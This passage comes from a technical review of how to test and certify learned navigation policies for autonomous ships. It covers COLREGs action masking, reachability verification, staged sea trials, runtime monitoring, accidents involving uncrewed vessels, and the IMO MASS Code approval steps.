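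Trials on real vehicles can leave out perception. Mari, Nawaf and Drap (2025), in *Digital Twin–Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, trained a policy for the BlueROV2, a small commercial underwater robot, to cross a rectangular area with about ten fixed obstacles. In cluttered simulations, the policy collided less than a conventional planner. They then ran it on the real robot, supervised through a 3D model of the site, but left trials with real obstacles and with camera or sonar input to future work. The trial is therefore evidence that the steering transfers to a real vehicle, but it didn't test whether the robot can detect obstacles. The policy also controls only heading, at constant speed, so the robot can't stop when every way ahead is blocked.

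*DUViN* (2025) covers some of what that trial left out. It reports tests of a learned, camera-based navigation system on a BlueROV2 in an indoor tank with real obstacles. Obstacle avoidance, altitude keeping and progress towards a goal were tested separately, which is useful because a vehicle can avoid every obstacle and still sink too close to the bottom.

Tests also need to check whether a vehicle stays inside its permitted area. In simulated shipwreck surveys reported in *DREAM* (2025), a vehicle controlled by an AI model without the project's added guidance sometimes drifted outside that area and covered only 60% of the wreck. With the guidance, the vehicle covered the whole wreck without a collision and used 27.5% fewer steps. A test that scored only collisions could have missed the drift, and one that scored only coverage would have shown a poor survey but not that the vehicle had left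 its area.

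## Proving compliance and blocking forbidden actions

Running more simulations tightens the bound on a policy's failure rate but never brings that bound to zero. An engineer can instead compute the reachable set, which contains every state a vessel could be in at a given time under stated assumptions, and show that no state in it breaks a rule. This can be done for the trained network before it goes on board, or for each possible action just before the vessel takes one. Krasowski and Althoff took the second approach in 2024, with a program that works out which actions comply with the formalised COLREGs and lets the learned policy choose only among those.

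### Ranked rules and a state machine

The program enforces the give-way and stand-on formulas described earlier, plus an emergency rule. In an emergency, the own ship must carry out an emergency manoeuvre until the danger has passed. This rule overrides all the others, followed by the three give-way rules, which rank equally, and then the stand-on rule.

A state machine tracks which rule applies. Its six states are no rule, stand-on, crossing, head-on, overtaking and emergency. A run begins in the no-rule state. When the ships come onto a collision course, the machine moves to the state for that type of encounter. It stays in a give-way state until the collision course ends or an emergency begins, so a change in geometry halfway through a turn cannot replace one give-way duty with another.

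The machine doesn't cover situations that the formulas miss. In the earlier example of a target 7° off the starboard bow on exactly the opposite heading, neither the head-on nor the crossing formula applies. The machine stays in the no-rule state, so the policy may turn to port. If it does, and the other ship follows Rule 14 and turns to starboard, both ships head for the same side, and only the emergency rule can prevent a collision.

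### Where the target ship could be

In an ordinary encounter, the program assumes that the target will hold its course and speed, as a stand-on vessel must. In a head-on encounter, the target should turn as well. Krasowski and Althoff consider the assumption conservative in that case, because the own ship has to turn further than it would if the target turned too.

To detect an emergency, the program assumes only that the target may accelerate in any direction by up to a = 0.045 metres per second squared and that its speed stays below 10 metres per second. After t seconds, the target could be anywhere within ½at² metres of the point it would have reached on a steady course. That is 81 metres after one minute, 324 after two and 729 after three. The speed limit rules out part of this circle, and the program enlarges the rest to allow for the ship's hull. An emergency begins if the own ship,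 holding its course and speed, would touch this area at any time in the next three minutes.

For cargo ships A and B from the earlier crossing example, that happens between four and five minutes before the collision if A has not given way. The test can also raise false alarms. Two ships on opposite courses at 12 knots, due to pass 600 metres apart, trigger it about three minutes before they pass, because the target could still turn into the own ship's path.

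### Masking the actions

Action masking changes the last step of the policy's decision. The network gives each action i a score zᵢ, and the mask mᵢ is 1 for an allowed action and 0 for a forbidden one. In the form that Cui and colleagues use for their boat, the policy then picks action i with probability

exp(zᵢ)·mᵢ / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)·mⱼ

Suppose a policy would choose among three actions with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If the mask forbids the first, the probabilities of the other two rise to 75% and 25%.

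Krasowski and Althoff's policy chooses among combinations of seven accelerations and seven turning rates. In the no-rule state, the mask allows all of them. In the stand-on state, it allows only the action that changes neither course nor speed. In a give-way state, a search decides what to allow:

1. The program takes the turning rates that change the heading by at least 20° in 40 seconds, in the required direction. Two qualify, and they turn the ship by about 27° and 41°.
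2. It simulates each turn and checks that the own ship stays clear of the target, with a safety margin around the target's hull, and that the ships are no longer on a collision course at the end.
3. If no turn passes, it adds another 40 seconds, in which the ship either keeps turning or straightens out at a constant or rising speed. It repeats this up to a limit of 200 seconds.

The mask allows the turns that begin a successful manoeuvre. Once the policy picks a turn, the ship follows it for at least 40 seconds and must then continue along a branch that passed the check.

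All checking happens outside the network, so even an untrained network choosing at random would satisfy the formulas. Developers can therefore retrain the policy without repeating the proof. However, the search is not guaranteed to find a manoeuvre. If it finds none, every mᵢ is 0 and the formula that uses mᵢ divides zero by zero, so an evaluator should check what the software does then.

### The emergency controller

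In an emergency, the mask leaves only one action, which lets a hand-written controller steer the own ship. Normally this controller heads for a point behind the target's stern. If the target is nearly ahead and facing the own ship, the own ship first turns 90°, because heading straight for that point would bring the two ships dangerously head-on. If the target is almost directly astern, the own ship accelerates straight ahead for a minute, provided the prediction shows that this will resolve the emergency whatever the target does.

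The COLREGs do not define how to minimise the risk of collision at this stage, or which states count as safe from then on. Krasowski and Althoff therefore had no specification to verify the controller against, and they state that they cannot verify that it minimises risk.

### What the theorem covers

Krasowski and Althoff prove that a vessel that takes only allowed actions satisfies the ranked formulas. They assume that:

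- there are two power-driven vessels, one of them autonomous;
- they are on the open sea, without traffic separation zones, traffic signs or fixed obstacles;
- the own ship moves exactly as its model predicts;
- the own ship knows the target's current position, heading and speed without error;
- no encounter rule applies at the start.

The method also needs a finite list of actions, because the program checks them one at a time.

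The theorem does not rule out collisions. In an emergency, the formula requires only an "emergency manoeuvre", which Krasowski and Althoff define as the output of their own controller. The vessel therefore satisfies the emergency rule by definition, even if the controller steers badly.

### Masked and unmasked policies

To test the method, Krasowski and Althoff trained policies to steer a simulated 175-metre container ship to a goal about 4.5 kilometres away. They constructed 2,000 dangerous encounters with one other ship, which sailed almost straight, and kept 600 of them for testing. They also took 49 encounters from a month of AIS data off the US coast and replaced one of the two ships in each with the container ship.

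The researchers compared three kinds of policy, with ten training seeds each. The baseline's reward penalised collisions but ignored the COLREGs. The rule-reward policy's reward included a COLREGs penalty from Meyer and colleagues. The third kind had the same reward as the second but trained with the mask on. They also tested the first two kinds with a mask added only after training.

| Policy | Constructed: reached goal | Constructed: collided | Constructed: violations per run | Recorded: reached goal | Recorded: collided | Recorded: violations per run |
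|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no mask | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | 83.1% | 0.41% | 0.75 |
| Rule reward, no mask | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | 84.7% | 0.41% | 0.82 |
| Baseline, mask added later | 44.0% | 0% | 0 | 78.3% | 0% | 0 |
| Rule reward, mask added later | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 82.4% | 0% | 0 |
| Trained with mask | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 78.2% | 0% | 0 |

The theorem predicts no violations, so their absence mainly confirms that the software works as intended. The violation counts for the unmasked policies are hard to interpret because a failure to give way counts once per encounter, but a breach of the stand-on duty counts again at every ten-second step.

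The absence of collisions is more informative, since the theorem does not guarantee it. The unmasked policies collided roughly 170 to 190 times in 6,000 constructed runs, and the masked ones never did. Those runs repeat the same 600 encounters with ten different networks, so a cautious 95% upper bound on the masked policies' collision rate in new encounters of this kind is about 0.5%, rather than the 0.05% that 6,000 independent runs would give. On recorded traffic, the unmasked rate of 0.41% represents two collisions in 490 runs, so the drop to zero with masking could easily be chance.

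In the constructed encounters, the other ship nearly always held its course. The encounters are therefore a good test of the difficult case in which the own ship stands on and the give-way vessel fails to act, but a poor test of the give-way manoeuvres, because the program assumes that the other ship will hold its course.

Adding the mask after training roughly halved arrivals in the constructed encounters. Krasowski and Althoff think the mask led the policies into situations that were rare or absent in training. Training with the mask recovered nearly all of the loss, although the average run took 647 seconds, compared with 544 for the unmasked rule-reward policy. On recorded traffic, adding the mask after training reduced arrivals by only two to five percentage points, so an evaluator who tested only on that traffic would miss most of the problem.

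In the constructed encounters, the emergency controller steered about 6% of the time when the policy had been trained with the mask, and about 10% when it had not. In a run of average length, 6% is 40 seconds of steering by a controller that has not been proven safe.

Some runs may also break the assumption about the start. Runs on recorded traffic begin about 2,000 metres before the closest approach, a distance a ship covers in less than five and a half minutes at 12 knots. If the ships are already on a collision course, the seven-minute test is true from the first step.

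### What later work has added

Other safety layers give weaker guarantees that a vessel will follow the rules. Cui and colleagues' mask roughly halved the training needed, but it checks only geometry, so it would allow a port turn in a head-on meeting if the ships stayed clear of each other.

A safety filter can also correct the chosen action instead of removing options in advance. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (Paine, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter built around a function that is positive as long as the vessels are safe. The filter only adjusts a command to keep that function from becoming negative, assuming worst-case behaviour from every other vessel. The on-water tests used three uncrewed vessels and one steered by a person, but no learned policy. Combining the filter with COLREGs behaviours gave the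 best safety and efficiency, which suggests that worst-case collision avoidance is a poor substitute for following the rules.

Another approach computes the controller from the specification instead of learning a policy. *Symbolic Control for Autonomous Docking of Marine Surface Vessels* (2025) replaces a vessel's continuous motion with a finite model that covers everything the vessel could do, and derives a docking controller with formal guarantees. The project included experiments on a real vessel.

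Lercher and colleagues, including Krasowski and Althoff, address encounters with more than two vessels. In one test case, three ships form a triangle in which each must give way to one neighbour and stand on for the other. If Krasowski and Althoff's mask treated each pair separately, one duty would require a turn of at least 20° and the other would forbid any turn, so no action would be allowed. Under Lercher and colleagues' ranking, all three ships turn to starboard and break their stand-on duties. Each ship had 41 possible manoeuvres. The two that would have kept the stand-on duty made the give-way score worse, so the audit classes the violation as forced.

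A mask could in principle allow only the manoeuvres that such a ranking accepts, but the method is not ready to run on board. Each vessel commits to a complete path before the encounter begins, and finding the exact solution requires checking every combination of paths, of which there were 164,934 in the largest case. The audit also depends on the list of manoeuvres, because a rule that no listed manoeuvre can satisfy might be satisfiable with a longer list.

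### Analysing the network itself

Direct reachability analysis can prove that a network is safe without a mask. It starts with a set of possible states, such as a range of positions and headings, and bounds every command the network could give within that set. It feeds those commands into the motion model to get the next set, and repeats this until the end of the run. If no set contains an unsafe state, the network is safe when it starts from any state in the first set.

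Exact sets require too much computation, so nearly all methods use slightly larger ones. *ReachLipBnB* (2022) describes how each enlarged set becomes the starting point for the next, so the excess builds up. Simple methods also lose the connection between a state and the command it produces. *ReachNN* (2019) identifies this weakness in methods that pass plain intervals from step to step.

Suppose a vessel is up to 10 metres to either side of its track, and its controller halves the error at each step. After one step, the true range is ±5 metres. A program that treats the position (±10) and the correction (±5) as independent adds the two ranges and gets ±15 metres. After ten steps, the true range is about ±1 centimetre and the computed range is ±577 metres.

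Tighter methods track these connections, but they are slower. In *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Everett, Habibi and How (2021) chose a faster but somewhat looser calculation and used some of the time saved to split the starting set into smaller pieces, which more than made up for the looseness.

In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) compared four current verification tools on 12 standard problems, none of which involves a vessel. The table gives the computing time for three of the tools.

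| Problem | Length of run | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | No proof |
| The same robot, trained on sets of states | 6 s | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Quadrotor reaching and holding a height | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | No proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | No proof | No result listed | No proof |

In the docking problem, simulations looked stable, but the reachable set CORA computed "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the specification, a speed limit that varies with distance. JuliaReach found a proof after its developers halved the range of starting velocities. The robot results are more encouraging because they show that developers can train a network to be easier to verify.

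For a ship, the number of starting sets would be harder to manage than the size of the network. Krasowski and Althoff's policy has two layers of 64 neurons, well within the range of these problems, but covering the earlier grid of two-ship encounters would take 100,000 starting sets. At 233 seconds each, the average for the underwater pipeline controller, verification would take about 270 days on one processor, and the pipeline runs lasted only 30 seconds.

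A more basic problem is that the target ship can move freely. At up to 10 metres per second, it could be as much as 4.2 kilometres from its present position after seven minutes. A proof that covers a whole encounter must therefore assume limits on what the target does, however precise the calculation. Krasowski and Althoff's emergency test predicts only three minutes ahead and restarts from the latest observation, which keeps the predicted area small enough to be useful.

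### How much the assumptions matter

A proof covers every case within its assumptions, including rare combinations that 10,000 random runs could miss. But the result can depend on those assumptions. In one of Sasaki and colleagues' problems, a network advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. From one starting climb rate, CORA proved the network safe if the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations, but the same network allowed a near mid-air collision when the pilot chose the worst one.

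Krasowski and Althoff's ship model has a similar weakness, because turns reach their full rate immediately. The gentler of the two give-way turns changes the heading by 27° in 40 seconds. Turns build up gradually in the simulator that Müller and colleagues used later, so the own ship would turn only about 11° in that time, less than the 20° that the mask assumes.

The limit on the target's acceleration also looks tight. If the target made that same 27° turn at 6 metres per second, it would be about 57 metres from where a steady course would have taken it, but the prediction allows for only 36 metres.

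An evaluator can test many of these assumptions more easily than the whole policy. The crew can test the ship model by ordering the two give-way turns on the real vessel, at different loads and in different winds, and measuring the heading after 40 seconds. The evaluator can test the limits on the target by checking how many manoeuvres in AIS records leave the predicted area. Krasowski and Althoff require limits that enclose real vessels' behaviour, and *Staying on Spec* cites methods that estimate reachable sets from data. The evaluator can easily include position errors by starting the prediction from a region instead of a point.

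Falsification can also test a masked policy. Müller and colleagues' search should find no violations while the assumptions hold, so any counterexample points to an error in the software or the proof. The evaluator can then relax one assumption at a time, for example by letting the target turn during a give-way manoeuvre, and measure how large a departure from the assumption leads to violations. The search can also look for encounters in which the mask leaves no action available.

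The emergency controller still needs ordinary statistical testing, because no proof covers how well it avoids collisions. The evaluator should start runs at the moment an emergency begins, include runs where the target vessel manoeuvres and runs where it holds its course, and report the controller's collision rate separately from the learned policy's.

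## Testing on the water and monitoring in operation

Simulated tests and proofs both depend on models of the ship, its sensors and the surrounding traffic. Tests with real hardware check those models, but the tests are slow and a failure can sink a boat. It therefore makes sense to replace the simulated parts with real ones in stages, so that most errors appear early, when they are easy to fix and do little damage.

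### From simulator to sea trial

The evaluator should set the limits in the last column before each stage begins.

| Stage | What becomes real | What it can reveal | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nothing except recorded data | Rule violations, rare failures, poor results in new waters | The failure rate when a rule applies is below the limit, and a fresh search finds no avoidable violation |
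| Hardware in the loop | Onboard computer, network and control software | Delays, lost messages, overload | The same encounters get the same verdicts as before, and the system copes with deliberate faults |
| Model basin | A small hull, its thrusters, waves | Errors in the motion model | Measured turns and stops stay within the simulator's error limits |
| Sheltered water | The vessel and its sensors | Missed detections, true turning and stopping distances | Manual override works every time, and the sensors detect small craft early enough |
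| Supervised sea trial | Ordinary traffic and weather | Unplanned encounters, crews who misread or overlook the vessel | The log contains enough encounters of each kind to support an application to operate |

A poor simulation result needs interpretation before anyone rejects the policy. *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)* (2025) reports that a simulated ferry under a learned policy collided in 42.8% of 250 episodes in environments the policy had not trained on. The collisions mainly involved obstacles the simulator had placed very close to the ferry or directly ahead of it. The ferry could use only its rear thruster and move only forward, so it had little room to escape. This policy isn't ready for the water, but the evaluator should find out how many of the 107 collisions were avoidable.

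In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a simulator sends artificial sensor signals to the computer that will go on board, and the computer's commands move the simulated ship. The tester can delay messages, disconnect a sensor or restart the computer in the middle of an encounter. The *Sim2Sea* boat travels at 10 knots and chooses a heading once a second, so each extra second of delay adds about five metres of travel on the old heading.

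In basin tests, engineers usually scale speeds and times by the square root of the length ratio so that the model's motion in waves is similar to the ship's. On a 1:30 model, a manoeuvre that takes the ship a minute takes 11 seconds, and a one-second computing delay has the same effect as a 5.5-second delay on the ship. Water friction doesn't follow this scaling, so turning and stopping trials on the ship itself are still necessary.

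Sheltered water is the first place to test the real sensors. The tester can start by adding virtual ships to the policy's observations, then use a crewed boat that follows an agreed track and always keeps an escape route. Repeating simulated encounters on the water shows whether the robustness scores agree. If an encounter scores +5 seconds in simulation but −2 seconds on the water, the simulator needs refitting before its other results can be trusted.

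The U.S. Coast Guard's *Oversight of Unmanned, Autonomous and Remote-Control Operations* (2026) gives non-binding guidance on what port officers should ask about sea trials in US waters, including the vessel's sensors, how far a human controls it, the procedures for lost communications or propulsion, the training of remote operators, and how vessel and operator will follow the COLREGs. Officers can also warn other mariners by radio broadcast or close an area temporarily. For trials on vessels that require inspection, the guidance encourages owners to record hours of use, alarms and maintenance.

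Hours alone don't show how often each rule applied, so the log should also count the encounters to which each rule applied and every time the operator took over. A takeover can hide a failure, so a trial with ten takeovers and no collisions may contain ten failures. For each takeover, the evaluator should restart the simulator from that moment and let the policy continue to see whether it would have failed.

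Longer supervised deployments could supply many more encounters. Six 33-foot vessels worked on the Great Lakes from April to November 2026, according to MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026), and the Coast Guard plans another test period in spring 2027. The U.S. Coast Guard (2026) says the vessels have "collision-avoidance artificial intelligence" and that operators monitor them around the clock and can take manual control. That description doesn't establish that a learned policy chooses the manoeuvres.

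### The Sim2Sea trials

Cui and colleagues note that learned policies for surface vessels have mostly been transferred from simulator to water in laboratories or other confined settings, though they ran their own trials in open water.

They trained in two simulated areas, each two kilometres square. One was a coast with fish farms to avoid, and the other was a port behind a breakwater. Each had three fixed obstacles and three that moved at constant speed around set loops and never reacted to the boat. The policy received an overhead picture built from chart, radar and AIS data. It also received a history of recent observations, from which it could infer how the boat was responding to its commands and to the current.

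To prepare the policy for real water, the researchers used domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's conditions so that the policy cannot rely on one exact set. They added small errors to observations and commands, and gave each training episode a current with a random main direction and peak strength. During the episode, the current stayed between 80% and 100% of its peak, with small disturbances in random directions. They then deployed the trained network on the boat without further training.

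| Method | Reached goal, simulated coast | Reached goal, simulated port |
|---|---|---|
| *Sim2Sea* policy | 93% | 90% |
| Learned policy with COLREGs terms in its reward | 83% | 77% |
| Learned policy with collision geometry in its reward | 77% | 47% |
| Hand-designed geometric controller | 70% | 67% |

These percentages are consistent with 30 runs per entry, ten for each of three training seeds. If that is the number of runs, the *Sim2Sea* policy succeeded in 55 of 60 runs and the COLREGs-reward policy in 48, a difference that could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.11). The *Sim2Sea* policy's lead over the hand-designed controller, which succeeded in 41, is less likely to be due to chance.

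At sea, the full policy steered smoothly to its goal in both areas. A version trained without domain randomisation oscillated rapidly around its path. A version without the observation history did worse, with erratic manoeuvres and collisions. The mask that removed dangerous headings only partly protected this version, because the mask assumed simple straight-line motion. With an example horizon of five control steps, the mask would cover only about 26 metres of travel at 10 knots.

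This is good evidence that domain randomisation and a memory of recent motion help a policy control a real hull. It is much weaker evidence about collision avoidance, because the coastline and fixed obstacles were virtual. The researchers also chose a separate version of the policy for each area, so each version was tested on a layout it had trained on.

Cui and colleagues publish tracks for the three versions in the two areas, but do not report the number of runs or of real ships encountered. If the full policy was run once in each area and succeeded both times, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 78%. Even after 20 independent real encounters without a failure, the bound would be 14%. The trials also did not measure compliance with the COLREGs.

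### Giving each specification a range of scores

A vessel in operation needs a monitor that predicts trouble early enough for someone to act. An ordinary STL monitor predicts one path for the target ship and computes one robustness score. If a wave pushes the target off that path, the score may stay negative until the vessels are very close.

pacSTL, the method that *Staying on Spec* uses, predicts a reachable set instead. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a kind of statistical guarantee. The researchers built the sets from a fairly small amount of real data:

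1. They drove model vessels across a laboratory pool about 100 times with random commands, while cameras tracked the motion. Subtracting the forces in their motion model from those implied by the measured motion left a disturbance, which includes the waves and the model's own errors.
2. They recorded the lowest and highest value of each component of the disturbance, separately for still water and waves. The simulator then drew disturbances evenly from between these limits.
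3. For each of four speed ranges, they simulated 1,500 runs and fitted compact ellipsoids around the states the vessel reached over the next 2.5 seconds.
4. They simulated another 1,500 runs to measure how often a vessel left the sets.

Even the least accurate series of sets contains at least 95.5% of new simulated paths, with a one-in-a-billion chance that the test runs were unrepresentative and this bound is wrong. The guarantee applies to the real vessel only if the disturbances there follow the simulated distribution. The researchers found disturbances outside the limits in two of 60 later runs in waves. This is unsurprising, because if the limits for one quantity come from n runs, the next run has a 2/(n + 1) chance of falling outside them, or about 2% for 100 runs. The disturbance has several components, which raises the chance that at least one falls outside its limits.

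At each time t, the monitor computes the lowest and highest score of every predicate h over the reachable set Rₜ:

low = min h(x) and high = max h(x), for all states x in Rₜ

It then combines these ranges by the usual STL rules. For "A and B", it takes the smaller of the two low ends and the smaller of the two high ends. In an invented example, "the target is in the crossing sector" scores between −3 and +1, and "there is a collision risk" scores between +0.5 and +2.5. The crossing encounter, which requires both, then scores between −3 and +1. A monitor that used only the middle of each range would get −1 and raise no alert.

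A positive score here means that the vessels are in an encounter, so it is a warning rather than a pass. The monitor raises the alarm as soon as the high end of the score's range is positive, because it can no longer rule out an encounter. It doesn't check whether the own ship then turns the right way.

### What the basin experiments found

The own ship was a 1.0-metre model tugboat and the target was a 2.6-metre model drillship. They met in an area of about four metres by seven, in still water or in waves 2.5 to 3.5 centimetres high. The monitor made about 1.4 evaluations per second. A conventional line-of-sight controller, not a learned policy, steered the tug towards a goal at 0.1 metres per second. After an alarm, the tug followed two new waypoints, which took it first about 46° to starboard and then parallel to its old course.

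The researchers compared pacSTL with ordinary STL and with a common risk measure, the time to the closest point of approach (TCPA), using 40 runs for each monitor. The totals below are calculated from the published rates, and the last column gives the range of the averages for head-on and crossing encounters in the two water conditions.

| Monitor | Missed encounters | Collisions | Average time from start to alarm |
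|---|---|---|---|
| TCPA | 1 | 1 | 3.0–5.0 s |
| Ordinary STL | 5 | 5 | 5.5–8.6 s |
| pacSTL | 0 | 0 | 4.0–5.6 s |

pacSTL looks better than ordinary STL, although five collisions against none in 40 runs each is just short of conventional significance (p ≈ 0.055). It gave earlier warnings in three of the four conditions and a marginally later one for crossings in waves. The experiment can't separate pacSTL from TCPA on collisions, since they differ by a single run. TCPA's weakness was inconsistency. It had the earliest average alarm in head-on encounters with waves, yet it missed one of those ten encounters and a collision occurred in one of the runs.

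Ordinary STL missed three of the six head-on encounters in still water, but none of the six ended in a collision. Avoiding a collision therefore didn't always require an alarm, so the collision counts partly depend on how closely the two models happened to approach.

At the scale of a 30-metre tug, the 2.5-second prediction would cover about 14 seconds, and the tug's speed would be about one knot. A monitor for a ship at normal speed would have to predict much further ahead, which would make its reachable sets larger. The basin's camera system also measured both positions very accurately, so the experiment did not test the monitor with radar or AIS errors.

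Using pacSTL with a learned policy would also require changing how the monitor predicts the own ship's motion. It assumes that the ship holds its course and speed, but a policy may be about to turn. Simulating the policy's next few actions would give a better prediction, though the evaluator would have to check that the monitor still runs fast enough.

### False alarms, late alarms and taking over

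Every basin run was set up to create an encounter, so the runs can show missed and late alarms but not the false-alarm rate. pacSTL's collision-risk test is likely to raise some false alarms because it checks whether the vessels are approaching fast enough to cover the distance between them within ten seconds, but not whether their paths would bring them into contact. In simulation, doubling that limit to 20 seconds brought the average alarm forward from 6.8 to 4.0 seconds after the start. A longer limit will usually also trigger alarms for more vessels that would have passed safely.

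When dangerous passes are rare, even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can raise more false alarms than real ones. If one pass in 100 is dangerous and the monitor detects it, but also raises an alarm in 5% of the safe passes, the operator receives about five false alarms for each real one. Operators may then start to ignore the alarms. If an alarm triggers a turn automatically, a stand-on vessel may break Rule 17 needlessly. A test for false alarms therefore needs many ordinary passes, with each type as common as it is in local traffic.

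An alarm can also be correct but too late. Of the five collisions with ordinary STL, at least three happened in encounters that the monitor had detected. A detection rate alone would count those as successes. What matters is whether the warning leaves enough time for everything that follows:

time needed = delay in the link + operator's response + time for the manoeuvre to work

In the earlier example of cargo ships A and B, A can still pass at half a nautical mile with a 60° turn until about three and a half minutes before the collision. An alarm seven minutes before the collision, when the encounter begins, would sound in every encounter, including those the policy would have handled correctly. An alarm that sounds only when the policy has missed the give-way deadline comes four and three-quarter minutes before the collision, which leaves the operator 75 seconds to notice it, understand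 the traffic and order the turn. The real margin is smaller because this calculation treats the turn as instantaneous.

Timing operators is the only reliable way to find out whether 75 seconds is enough for them to respond to an alarm. The tester should trigger alarms without notice during long watches, including while the operator is dealing with another vessel, and measure the time from each alarm to the operator's first effective command. The average response time is a poor guide because the slow responses cause the accidents. If operators respond to all of 59 independent alarms within 75 seconds, the tester can be 95% confident that at least 95% of responses under those conditions would be that fast.

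The vessel needs a fallback state that it can enter by itself if operators are too slow, and regulators have their own requirements for this state. Recent accidents show that stopping, the obvious choice, can be dangerous because a small stationary vessel can be hard to see.

### Accidents with uncrewed vessels

Accident reports rarely describe the control software well enough to tell whether it contained a learned component. None of the accidents below is evidence that a learned navigation policy made a wrong decision.

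*Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026), from the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, describes the best-documented case from 2025. On 19 September 2025, the 22.4-metre crew transfer vessel *Iceni Legend* collided with X18, a 4.58-metre uncrewed survey vessel, in a wind farm off the English coast. X18 sank, and *Iceni Legend* returned to port taking in water through its damaged bow. Nobody was hurt. The sky was clear and the sun was low. The interim report does not give a cause or describe how X18 was controlled, so X18 may have used a learned component, but this is unconfirmed.

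*Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*, from the confidential reporting programme CHIRP, describes what may be the same accident. In that account, the crew transfer vessel was heading into the sun's reflection, and its crew did not see the low-lying USV.

Two accidents happened during US Navy tests in the summer of 2025. In one of them, in July, an autonomous boat stalled off California, and a second autonomous boat hit it while officials tried to fix a software fault, Reuters reported. A video shows the moving boat striking a wave and riding over the other's foredeck, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone on Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). Calling the boats autonomous does not establish whether a learned policy was steering either one.

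StratNews Global's *US Navy’s Drone Fleet To Counter China Faces Major Setbacks* reports that a few weeks earlier, an autonomous boat suddenly accelerated while under tow, and the captain of the support boat was thrown into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical attention. The AI Incident Database (2026) summarises the reported causes as software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the onboard systems and external autonomy software. It lists the case as an AI incident, but these causes don't suggest that a learned policy's decision was responsible. Hardware-in-the-loop tests are well suited to finding such breakdowns if they include towing, start-up and other times when the vessel should ignore propulsion commands.

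An older collision has been explained more fully. In August 2024, a 45-foot recreational boat on Lake Erie ran into a 15.7-foot research vessel operated by NOAA. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) summarises the October 2026 findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The research vessel was holding position automatically, returning to preset waypoints whenever it drifted more than 150 feet. It could not assess or avoid traffic on its own, so no learned navigation policy was involved. Only about a foot of its hull showed above the water, and it could not sound a warning.

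A remote pilot was watching, but the NTSB judged this passive monitoring insufficient for an area with many recreational boats. The person steering the other boat never saw the vessel. Swanson (2026) adds in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding* that the boat had no AIS, its radar mast was folded down, and nobody was monitoring the radio. The NTSB recommended that NOAA test whether other boaters can detect its vessels, and match remote monitoring to each vessel's actual autonomy, operating mode and location.

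A realistic test for a small vessel has to include a target that never notices it. Suppose a survey vessel travelling at 3 knots has to move 50 metres to clear the path of a boat approaching at 20 knots. This takes about 32 seconds, during which the boat covers 330 metres. If a remote operator needs another 30 seconds to respond, the vessel has to detect the boat at about 640 metres. A policy that works only when the other crew reacts would fail this test, and so would a good policy with sensors that detect small boats only within 300 metres.

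Decisions by the people in charge can also take a vessel outside the conditions it was tested in. SuperyachtNews' *CHIRP Report* describes an uncrewed survey vessel that capsized on its way home after commercial pressure had extended its mission beyond the planned weather limits. In CHIRP's *Near miss between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV)*, an uncrewed vessel and its support boat left a fuelling jetty and were surrounded by yachts, with no room to manoeuvre. Monitoring therefore has to cover the weather forecast and traffic density as well as individual encounters, and somebody needs the authority to end a mission before the vessel reaches its limits.

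## From test results to permission to operate

An evaluator can report that a policy gave way in 90% of the encounters that required it, but for a merchant ship, the flag state (the government of the country where the ship is registered) decides whether that is good enough. The flag state can delegate surveys and certification to a recognised organisation, usually a classification society such as DNV, which writes technical standards for ships and inspects ships.

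In May 2026, IMO adopted the MASS Code, its voluntary safety code for maritime autonomous surface ships. Flag states have had the code to work from since 1 July 2026. The full text is in an annex to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026).

### Which vessels the Code covers

The Code applies to cargo ships covered by chapter I of SOLAS, the main convention on safety at sea. In practice, these are ships of at least 500 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) on international voyages. The Code excludes warships, high-speed cargo craft and government ships on non-commercial service. It can apply to a fully crewed ship if even one function, such as navigation, runs without human intervention.

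The Code would cover hardly any vessel that has carried a learned policy on the water. The *Sim2Sea* boat is far too small, and underwater vehicles are not surface ships. The uncrewed vessels in the recent accidents also fall outside the Code. The survey vessel that sank in the wind farm was under five metres long, and the others belonged to NOAA or were in US Navy tests. IMO invites governments to apply the Code to ships below 500 gross tonnage "as far as practicable", but national rules matter more for small craft.

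The rules for operating autonomous vessels vary by country. The third edition of the UK's Workboat Code has an annex for remotely operated uncrewed vessels under 24 metres, while the U.S. Coast Guard has issued non-binding guidance on sea trials. Classification societies add their own standards. DNV, for example, offers optional class notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships, which distinguish decision support from supervised and full autonomy. A notation means that a ship met the society's rules, but the ship still needs permission from its flag state and from any country whose waters it enters.

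### Five steps to a certificate

The Code sets out an approval process in five steps, which may overlap. The last column shows where an evaluator's work fits in.

| Step | What the applicant submits | The evaluator's part |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design development | Concept of operations, outline design, first risk assessment, draft approval basis | Writing the specification |
| Preliminary design approval | Full risk assessment, division of tasks between people and software, list of departures from existing rules, test plan | Choosing encounters, simulators and pass marks |
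| Testing | Test procedures in advance, then reports that link each result to the plan | Simulations, searches for violations, trials |
| Final approval | Final documents and a summary of why the design is equivalent to what existing rules require | Listing unresolved failures and the limits they imply |
| Operation | Updates whenever the approved concept or its assumptions change | Monitoring and retesting |

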